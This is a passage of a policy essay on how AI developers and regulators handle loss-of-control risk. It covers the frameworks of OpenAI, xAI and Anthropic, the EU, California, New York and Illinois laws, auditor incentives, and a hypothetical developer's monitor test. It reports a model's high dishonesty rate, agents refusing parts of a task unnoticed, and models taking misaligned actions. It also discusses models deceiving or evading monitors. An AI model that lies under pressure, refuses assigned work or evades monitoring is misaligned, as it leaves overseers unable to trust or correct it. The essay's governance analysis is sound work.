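OpenAI wrote the *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet Californian and European legal requirements. It includes loss of control as a full category alongside cyber offence, weapons and harmful manipulation. OpenAI defines loss of control as the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and includes autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The threshold for harm is also much lower, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. OpenAI still uses the older framework for its own approach to the most serious risks.

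OpenAI now says that it estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control, a year after it judged most of the subject unready for tracking. It bases the estimates on three tiers. In the lowest, a model completes complicated tasks and deceives people only in narrow tests that prompt it to. In the middle tier, a model works about as well as a human expert on long projects and can reliably evade many kinds of monitoring. In the highest, a model outperforms the best experts on most projects, and monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out that it is escaping control. OpenAI calls the tiers exploratory except where they concern self-improvement, which it had already found measurable.

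It is hard to test whether a model belongs in the top tier, because part of the definition of that tier is that the tests no longer work. Monitors could find nothing wrong with either a well-behaved model or a very capable deceptive one. OpenAI has partly addressed this problem by sometimes treating a model as over a threshold when it could not rule that out. If it applied this practice strictly to loss of control, any sufficiently capable model would move into the top tier as soon as staff began to doubt their monitors.

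After incidents involving its own agents in the summer of 2026, OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". It began requiring stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and estimated that its new monitoring takes roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored. An expense of that size suggests that the monitoring is more than paperwork. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, continues. The company is working towards "safety cases", the reasoned arguments used in aviation and nuclear power to show that a system is safe enough, but admits it can't yet make them as rigorous as those industries do. Its latest account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, published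 in November, describes containment during research and alignment tests before models are used inside the company.

### xAI's dishonesty score

xAI had no trouble admitting the risk. When xAI (2025) published its framework in August 2025, loss of control was one of only two major categories, and the company promised quantitative thresholds for both. The difficulty lay in choosing something to count.

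xAI chose MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model will make statements that contradict its own beliefs when pressured. According to AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, xAI would accept the risk of deploying a system if its dishonesty rate was below 50%, and planned to add thresholds from other benchmarks.

MASK has some bearing on loss of control because people supervise models partly by asking them what they have done, and a model that lies under pressure is harder to supervise. AI Lab Watch therefore goes slightly too far in objecting that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. But lying in a conversation is very different from resisting shutdown, and one score can't measure every way of losing control. A developer could also train a model to do well on MASK without changing how it behaves when it has access to a company's servers.

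The proxy makes a breach easier to detect than vaguer methods do. Within weeks, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model with a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. An updated version of the same critique, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, points out that xAI did not directly acknowledge breaking its own rule. The company argued instead that the model posed a low risk because its dangerous abilities were weaker than those of Grok 4, and that the score was not a serious concern because people would use the model for coding and not as a general assistant.

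Some of this is reasonable, since a weaker model can do less damage. The argument about coding is less convincing, because a programming agent edits files and runs commands, so it may do more harm than a chatbot if it deceives its user. Critics could catch the breach only because xAI had published a figure, and the same release would have looked like compliance if xAI had promised to keep dishonesty "acceptably low".

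A company can use a benchmark defensively by setting the limit where its models will pass, or by choosing a test that is easy to run and treating it as a measure of something much broader. If a model fails, the company can still explain why the result didn't matter in this case, and then the only consequence is embarrassment.

xAI has since rewritten the framework twice. In the December 2025 version, xAI stated that it complied with California's law and kept the same two categories. The June 2026 version follows the European code of practice, and loss of control has become one domain in a longer list. xAI adds that the domains may overlap, as they must if a model that nobody can control might also carry out a cyberattack.

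### Anthropic's verdicts in words

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports, in which it argues for a rating in plain words. In the August 2026 report, described in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), it raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes environments from "very low" to "low". It had seen models take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks, though it thought those known behaviours were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations also made it less certain.

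The company thought its existing arguments would probably still have supported "very low", but it chose the higher rating because of the uncertainty. On a risk matrix, or under a rule that risks must be measurable, uncertainty tends instead to keep a risk's rating low or exclude the risk. A written argument can also account for an unusual event that no benchmark covers, which is useful for a danger this poorly understood.

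In the same report, Anthropic also rated the risk from automated research as low, but it had become less confident because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models. It gave the same rating both to the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons and to the risk from novel ones, while stressing substantial uncertainty about the latter. Anthropic thus rated all four risks "low", although it can hardly think they are equally serious. Cox found that risk matrices can also give the same rating to very different risks.

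Suppose that Larkfield's safety team uses "very low" for a yearly chance under 0.1% and "low" for 0.1% to 1%, and that the harm would be $100 billion. Changing the rating from "very low" to "low" raises the expected loss from under $100 million a year to as much as $1 billion. A reader who thinks "low" extends to 5% would estimate up to $5 billion a year. Unless the team publishes its bands, readers can't tell whether the change was large.

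Anthropic applies what it calls a "societal cost-benefit test", and concluded that the benefits of its current deployments outweighed the risks it had identified. The company earns money from those deployments and writes the assessment itself. The assessment could be biased even if its author is honest, because an author who expects the launch to go ahead may look harder for arguments that support it, as people do when they defend a position they have already taken.

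Outside review is the obvious corrective. Anthropic changed its policy in April 2026 so that its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints part of its board, can request external reviews of Risk Reports and must approve the reviewers. The company must now also disclose when it has cut passages from a public report, according to Benzinga, and may divide the uncut version among several reviewers. This lets specialists check the parts they know best, but could mean that no outsider sees the whole argument.

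Anthropic's report on its alignment research includes some embarrassing details. Claude agents had refused parts of a task, and nobody noticed until a manual check three days later. Anthropic also estimated that written reasoning had leaked into the calculation of training rewards in at least 2.7% of episodes for two models, which could teach a model to make its reasoning look good. It wants to reduce this to below 0.1%. A company concerned only with protecting itself would probably not have disclosed these problems. Still, mistakes that can be measured and fixed are the easiest to admit, and a reader could learn more from the report about the leak than about the chance of disaster.

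OpenAI's interest in safety cases brings it closer to Anthropic's method. If both companies continue this way, the quality of the reviewers will matter more than that of the thresholds.

### The pledge to pause

For more than two years Anthropic also had a firmer rule. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that the original policy of September 2023 set out "AI Safety Levels", the protections required at each level of capability. If Anthropic couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level, it would pause development and deployment. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described this as a public commitment not to "train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

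Anthropic removed the pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported, under the headline *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had learned about the policy's shortcomings as well as its benefits, and that new measures would make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Anthropic's rewritten *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates recommendations for the whole industry from the company's own safety roadmap and covers competitors in an appendix.

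The argument for a conditional pledge is that pausing alone may achieve little. Suppose Larkfield's models carry a 1% chance of catastrophe a year and its rivals' models 4% between them. If Larkfield pauses and its customers move to rivals, whose combined risk rises to 4.5%, the total falls from 5% to 4.5%. If the rivals respond by speeding up development and their risk rises to 5.5%, the pause has made everybody less safe.

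Nobody can observe which of these outcomes would happen, and the company making the estimate wants to continue. Several developers could each conclude in good faith that they lack a significant lead, in which case none would stop. Power described the same trap in his discussion of bland references.

In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one critic called the move from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive". He thought the old text had been very clear about when Anthropic would pause, and that the company could have included a condition from the start if it had meant one. The complaint is partly about trust, since employees, customers and policymakers may have relied on the old promise and now have reason to trust the next one less.

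In terms of secondary risk management, the old pledge was a danger to Anthropic in the same way that an unfunded register entry is a danger to Larkfield. It recorded in advance what the company should do, so if Anthropic had broken it, critics could have pointed to the exact commitment. Dropping the pledge removed that risk without making any model safer. A more generous reading is that Anthropic no longer expected to keep the promise and preferred to admit it. Both readings can be true, and the policy's text isn't enough to distinguish between them.

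OpenAI's 2025 framework includes a milder condition. The company may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but only if it rigorously confirms that this has happened, judges that the overall risk won't rise meaningfully, announces the change publicly and stays more protective than the rival. The last two requirements make it harder for OpenAI to quietly use competition as an excuse.

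A company without a general pledge may still pause. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. But OpenAI paused after something had gone wrong, while Anthropic's original rule was meant to take effect before anything did.

### Grades from outside

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, asks reviewers to grade AI companies in six domains. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and the top grade in five domains, thanks to its transparency, safety framework, technical research and governance. Anthropic kept first place five months after dropping its pledge to pause. Meta rose from sixth to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, the Chinese developer DeepSeek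 and the French company Mistral received failing grades.

OpenAI led the remaining domain, Risk Assessment, which comes closest to judging how well a company identifies its risks. The Future of Life Institute attributes OpenAI's lead to a broader set of evaluations and varied work with external testers. Both are useful, and external testers provide a check on a company's own assessment. But if reviewers reward breadth of testing, a company can improve its grade by adding evaluations for risks that are already easy to test, while loss of control stays in an exploratory tier.

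A ranking also shows only which developers are ahead of others. When assessors gave one developer 10% for its excuse for omitting misalignment, they judged a specific decision against a standard, which is more informative about risk identification than an overall rank. But their method is limited to scoring what companies write. It would have given xAI credit in August 2025 for having a numerical threshold at all, and readers had to check the data sheet for xAI's next model to learn that the threshold hadn't stopped the release.

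## Legal duties and other remedies for defensive registers

In 2025, xAI released a model that broke the limit in the company's own safety framework, and it suffered little more than embarrassment. California has since made that kind of breach punishable by a fine. Officials in Europe and several American states have begun to name the catastrophic risks, including loss of control, that AI developers must assess. A company that drops such a risk from its register because it is hard to score now takes on a legal risk.

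### What the rules require

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes furthest in prescribing what an assessment must contain. Signatories must always assess loss of control, cyberattack, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. As CSET explains, they estimate the likelihood and severity of each risk, decide whether it is acceptable, and add safeguards until it is. They must also look for other risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights.

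The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) adds that signatories will often need to use at least state-of-the-art methods, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk. No method can yet conclusively rule out loss of control, so a one-line register entry on it should be hard to defend.

Signing the code is voluntary. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025) describes the code as a way for providers to show that they comply with the AI Act, which binds them whether or not they sign.

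The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. That incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon, such as a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

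Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework describing how they handle ten subjects, including the risk that a model in internal use gets around its oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. If Larkfield, the invented developer, earned that much, the state would learn of the risk recorded in Larkfield's loss-of-control entry, because it concerned a model in internal use.

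New York's RAISE Act uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. The governor signed it in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The state opened a registration portal on 10 November, as Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours start once the company has facts that make it reasonable to believe an incident occurred, so it can't extend the deadline by delaying its own conclusion. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November.

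Illinois's governor signed a third state AI safety law on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). It is the only one of the three that requires independent audits.

| Rules | Status in November 2026 | Outside check | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code and AI Act | Code published in July 2025; the Act allows fines from August 2026 | The Commission can demand documents and evaluate models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
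| California, SB 53 | In force | No audit | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Starts on 1 January 2027 | No audit, but a state-backed centre will help review frameworks | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Starts on 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | Annual independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

### What the definitions leave out

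Under SB 53 and the Illinois law, a fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as damage to property. This matters for secondary risk because a prospectus can treat a catastrophe as a loss to investors, but under these laws a risk is catastrophic only if it threatens people or property.

The definition also requires a single incident, so it excludes the gradual disruption that some researchers count as loss of control. Forty separate accidents with two deaths each would fall outside it too.

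Most of the incidents that a developer must report involve harm that has already happened. A developer must report the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, only if the theft results in injury or death. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, one of the changes that narrowed the bill was limiting some reportable incidents to those that cause harm. Legislators also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

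One important exception is that a developer must report a model that uses deception to subvert its monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. This duty applies even if nobody has been hurt, so regulators could learn about misalignment before a disaster. However, the company makes the first judgement about whether the risk has materially increased, and a manager who would prefer not to report has some room to decide that it hasn't.

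### Fines for broken promises

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by an advocacy group, argues that transparency alone is not enough, but credits SB 53 with holding developers to their own commitments. Under it, an attorney general would have had an easy case over xAI's numerical limit on dishonesty but almost none over a vague promise, so a cautious lawyer might advise a developer to take the numbers out of its framework.

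Under SB 53, a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so it can't quietly remove a number. It also may not make materially false or misleading statements about its risks or its compliance. But the law doesn't require the framework to include a number. According to an Assembly committee analysis, an earlier version of the bill set no particular standards for safety plans and only required developers to explain whether and how they managed catastrophic risks.

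The fine is a weak threat, since $1 million is about 18 hours of sales for a company with $500 million in revenue. Bad publicity would probably cost more, so the law's effect depends largely on the developer's fear for its reputation. Loss of control got onto Larkfield's register because of a reviewer's likely criticism. State officials could put similar pressure on developers if they read the summaries carefully and ask about what is missing.

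### Symbolic compliance

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied a similar problem in American civil rights law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but left employers to work out how to comply. In *Working Law* (2016), she describes how personnel managers and lawyers responded with written policies, grievance procedures and equal opportunity offices. Some of these changed how employers treated people, while others mainly showed good intentions.

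Judges then increasingly treated such a policy as evidence that an employer had not discriminated. Edelman and her colleagues found that this deference grew over time in a sample of federal court decisions from 1965 to 1999. Edelman calls this "legal endogeneity", because the organizations that a law regulates come to determine much of what it means.

Major AI developers were writing safety frameworks before SB 53 made them compulsory. The law's opening findings state that these developers had "voluntarily established" the frameworks as a best practice. Anthropic supported the bill. Legislators may have copied the frameworks because they were a good idea, but companies writing them voluntarily had reason to choose promises they could keep. A court deciding whether a developer behaved reasonably may compare its framework with others that share the same weaknesses.

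OpenAI's two frameworks provide some early, mixed evidence on whether legal duties help. OpenAI gave loss of control a full category only in the framework it wrote for regulators, so legal duties can get a company to write down a neglected risk. But that framework's harm threshold and list of crimes closely match California's definition, and OpenAI held back Astra under the older framework. It would be better evidence that the laws affect decisions if a developer delayed a launch or paid for a safeguard because of an assessment it had to file.

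Legal advice to companies also fits Edelman's account. The National Law Review tells developers to begin with a "coverage memorandum" on whether the New York law applies to them, and describes the safety framework deliverable as a published document backed by procedures and records. This is weak evidence, though, because a legal guide would list documents even if engineers were also changing their systems.

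Public evidence will remain scarce for a while. California's first annual summary of incident reports, which won't identify the companies, is due in 2027, and Illinois's is due by 2029. Both states exempt the internal-use summaries from public records requests. This exemption may make developers franker, but it also prevents researchers from checking whether they are.

Formal compliance structures also differ in how much they achieve. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, followed 708 American workplaces from 1971 to 2002. Diversity training did little to increase the share of women and Black Americans in management, while making particular people responsible for increasing it had the largest effect. If AI safety works in the same way, regulators should ask who has the authority to act on an assessment.

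### Auditors with reputations to protect

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires auditors to assess a developer's internal controls, including whether the developer has given real authority to the senior staff responsible for them. Auditors may see unredacted documents, and the lead auditor must sign the report. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the findings.

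Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the audit requirement the law's most significant difference from the other two. New York legislators had considered one, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) reports that the final RAISE Act omitted it.

Illinois auditors check whether a developer complies with the Act's section on frameworks. A developer might pass by publishing a weak framework that covers all ten subjects and following it exactly. The developer also chooses its auditor, and the Act does not stop it from switching the next year.

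Power's argument started with auditors' fears for themselves. He predicted in 2004 that reports on internal control would settle into a standard form with "defensive, uninformative wording". He also observed that auditors tended to give opinions on management's process because they worried about liability if they vouched for its effectiveness.

An auditor who earns $2 million a year from Larkfield might suspect that Larkfield's monitoring would miss a model that was trying to evade it. Suppose reporting this would raise the chance of losing the client next year from 10% to 40%, an expected cost of $600,000. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance of a disaster and, if one happens, a 50% chance that the auditor is blamed for staying silent and pays a $20 million penalty. The expected cost of silence is then $100,000, so the auditor would keep quiet or describe the monitoring as "an area for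 continued development".

The same auditor would readily report a late quarterly filing, because Larkfield could not dispute it and the state could easily notice if the auditor missed it. Fear of blame can also make auditors more candid. If the auditor stood to lose a firm worth $200 million, as Andersen's partners lost theirs, silence would have an expected cost of $1 million and the auditor would include the criticism in the report.

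New York is trying an arrangement that doesn't depend on the developer's fees. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that a centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, will evaluate advanced AI systems independently. It will also help the state office that implements the act to review developers' frameworks. The centre's staff will have no client to lose, but after an accident they may find it hard to admit that they approved the framework.

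In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies with access comparable to employees'. The Indian Express (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the direction of Amodei's essay but said the details needed working through.

An embedded evaluator could see which risks staff raise and how the wording changes before an entry is final, as Themsen did by sitting in on the Danish rail meetings. Those changes rarely survive in the documents an annual auditor reads. But Kaplan and Mikes (2012) warn in *Managing Risks* that risk managers who work inside a business unit can "go native" and help deals go through instead of questioning them. Evaluators who hope to work for the developer later, or who need its permission to publish, would also have reason to soften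 their criticism. The promises will be worth more if someone other than the developer appoints the evaluators and they can publish their disagreements without the developer's approval.

### Different treatment for different risks

Kaplan and Mikes also propose dividing risks into three kinds and managing each differently. Preventable risks, such as an employee taking bribes, arise inside the company and bring no benefit, and the company can deal with them through rules and audits. A company accepts strategy risks to earn a return, so they need discussion among people who are free to disagree. At NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, one of Kaplan and Mikes's examples, a board of independent experts challenges engineers' designs and risk estimates. External risks, such as earthquakes, are beyond the company's control, so it can only imagine them in advance and plan to limit the damage.

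Loss of control at Larkfield could be any of these three types of risk. An engineer who breaks the rules by giving an agent an administrator's password creates a preventable risk. Building more autonomous agents because customers will pay for them is a strategy risk, and a rival's runaway model attacking Larkfield's servers is an external one. An executive who files the whole subject under external risks treats a business decision as bad luck. Splitting the entry by type would make this harder. It would also prevent a password check from replacing a discussion about how autonomous the models should be.

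The scheme is sensible, but Kaplan and Mikes support it mostly with examples of companies whose methods they admire. A comparison between companies that separated their risks and similar ones that didn't would be more convincing.

### Protecting judgement and dissent

Power's remedies are broader. He wants organizations to observe and challenge the effects of their controls, and to experiment rather than merely comply. He recommends using scenarios to stimulate the imagination, not as predictions. Larkfield's managers could ask which of the engineers' answers to auditors, lawyers and insurers changed a decision in the past year, stop collecting some of the others for six months, and see whether anything gets worse.

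Power also calls for "safe havens" for professional judgement, meaning that the public would accept that reasonable judgements can turn out to be wrong. Professionals would still be accountable for their decisions, and he would still punish outright rogues. He admits that these ideas are idealistic and incomplete.

SB 53 contains a small safe harbor of this kind. Its ban on misleading statements does not apply to statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. The exemption is one of the changes that narrowed the bill, and a careless company may try to use it as an excuse. But it also protects a safety researcher who honestly estimates a 1% risk and turns out to be wrong. Without the exemption, her company's lawyers would have reason to remove the estimate.

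A log of rejected risks would deal with the omissions directly. Each time staff decided against an entry, they would record the original wording, the reason, who decided and when to reconsider. In a day, an outside reviewer could read a list of everything that the Danish rail meetings left out. The reviewer could then look for patterns, such as the same department's warnings being rejected every time, and could check after a few years which rejected risks had materialized.

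Like a register entry, the log could be used as evidence against the company, so staff might stop raising doubtful risks or discuss them only in person. American hospitals faced a similar problem with their analyses of errors. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 gives these analyses some protection from use in lawsuits when hospitals send them to specialist organizations, but courts can still obtain the patient's medical record. A law for AI developers could protect the log in the same way and leave the underlying test results available to claimants. Claimants would lose some evidence, so the protection is worth granting only if somebody outside the company reads the log.

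Whistleblower rules help when a warning has failed inside the company. California protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents when they report to the attorney general or a federal authority. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that her disclosure contributed to the company's decision to punish her, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her anyway.

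Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the employee who made the report, and share the disclosures with directors at least quarterly. California's SB 53 contains the same requirements, although Davis Wright Tremaine presents them as an Illinois improvement on California law. The channel could be more useful than the right to contact the attorney general, because a warning could reach the board without passing through the people who merge and rank the register's entries. A disclosure that accuses a director need not be shared with that director.

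These protections are still poorly suited to vague worries. The Danish project manager who distrusted a supplier could hardly have described a specific and substantial danger. California also dropped contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections, and New York's final act has no such protections.

### Two versions of one entry

Larkfield wants to let its research agents change the code of its own training systems. Staff planted 40 simulated attempts to disable the monitoring, and the monitor caught 30. Here are two ways to write the risk register entry for loss of control. All the figures are invented.

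| Field | Defensive version | Informative version |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Legal and reputational exposure from unexpected model behaviour | An agent disables its monitoring, copies itself to outside servers and attacks other organizations |
| Loss | Fines, claims and lost customers | About $10 billion to people outside Larkfield, which could pay at most $2 billion |
| Likelihood | Remote | 2% chance of an attempt per year; the monitor misses about a quarter of test attempts |
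| Response | Publish the framework, review it yearly, obtain legal approval | Improve the monitor and repeat the test with new attempts |
| Owner | Joint risk committee | Head of safety, who can suspend the agents' access |
| Next decision | Note at the annual review | No wider access until the monitor catches at least 38 of 40 |

Larkfield could draft a lawful summary for the state from either entry. The defensive one is true, since a serious incident would bring fines and claims. The responses it lists may also satisfy an auditor, but none of them makes the monitor catch more attempts.

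Whether Larkfield improves the monitor depends partly on whose loss the entry describes. Suppose the improvement would cost $9 million this year, including the cost of the delay, and would reduce missed attempts from 25% to 5%.

| | Expected harm to others | Expected loss to Larkfield |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor misses 25% | $50 million | $10 million |
| Monitor misses 5% | $10 million | $2 million |
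| Reduction | $40 million | $8 million |

The improvement costs $1 million more than it saves Larkfield, so a manager who counts only the company's loss would turn it down, while one who also counts the harm to others would approve it. The informative entry doesn't force a manager to care about outsiders, but it gives the board the figure and makes a refusal visible.

The informative entry also increases Larkfield's legal risk. If the company widened the agents' access after the monitor caught only 30 attempts, a claimant could quote the limit the company had ignored. Lawyers would probably ask the safety team to replace the number with "satisfactory performance", and the board would then have no fixed threshold for refusing wider access.

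The head of safety should not trust the number too much either. A monitor with a true miss rate of 15% would still catch at least 38 of 40 attempts in about one test in 20, and a model that recognizes a planted attempt may behave differently in a real one. The entry should therefore give the date of the next test and name someone outside the safety team to design the attempts.
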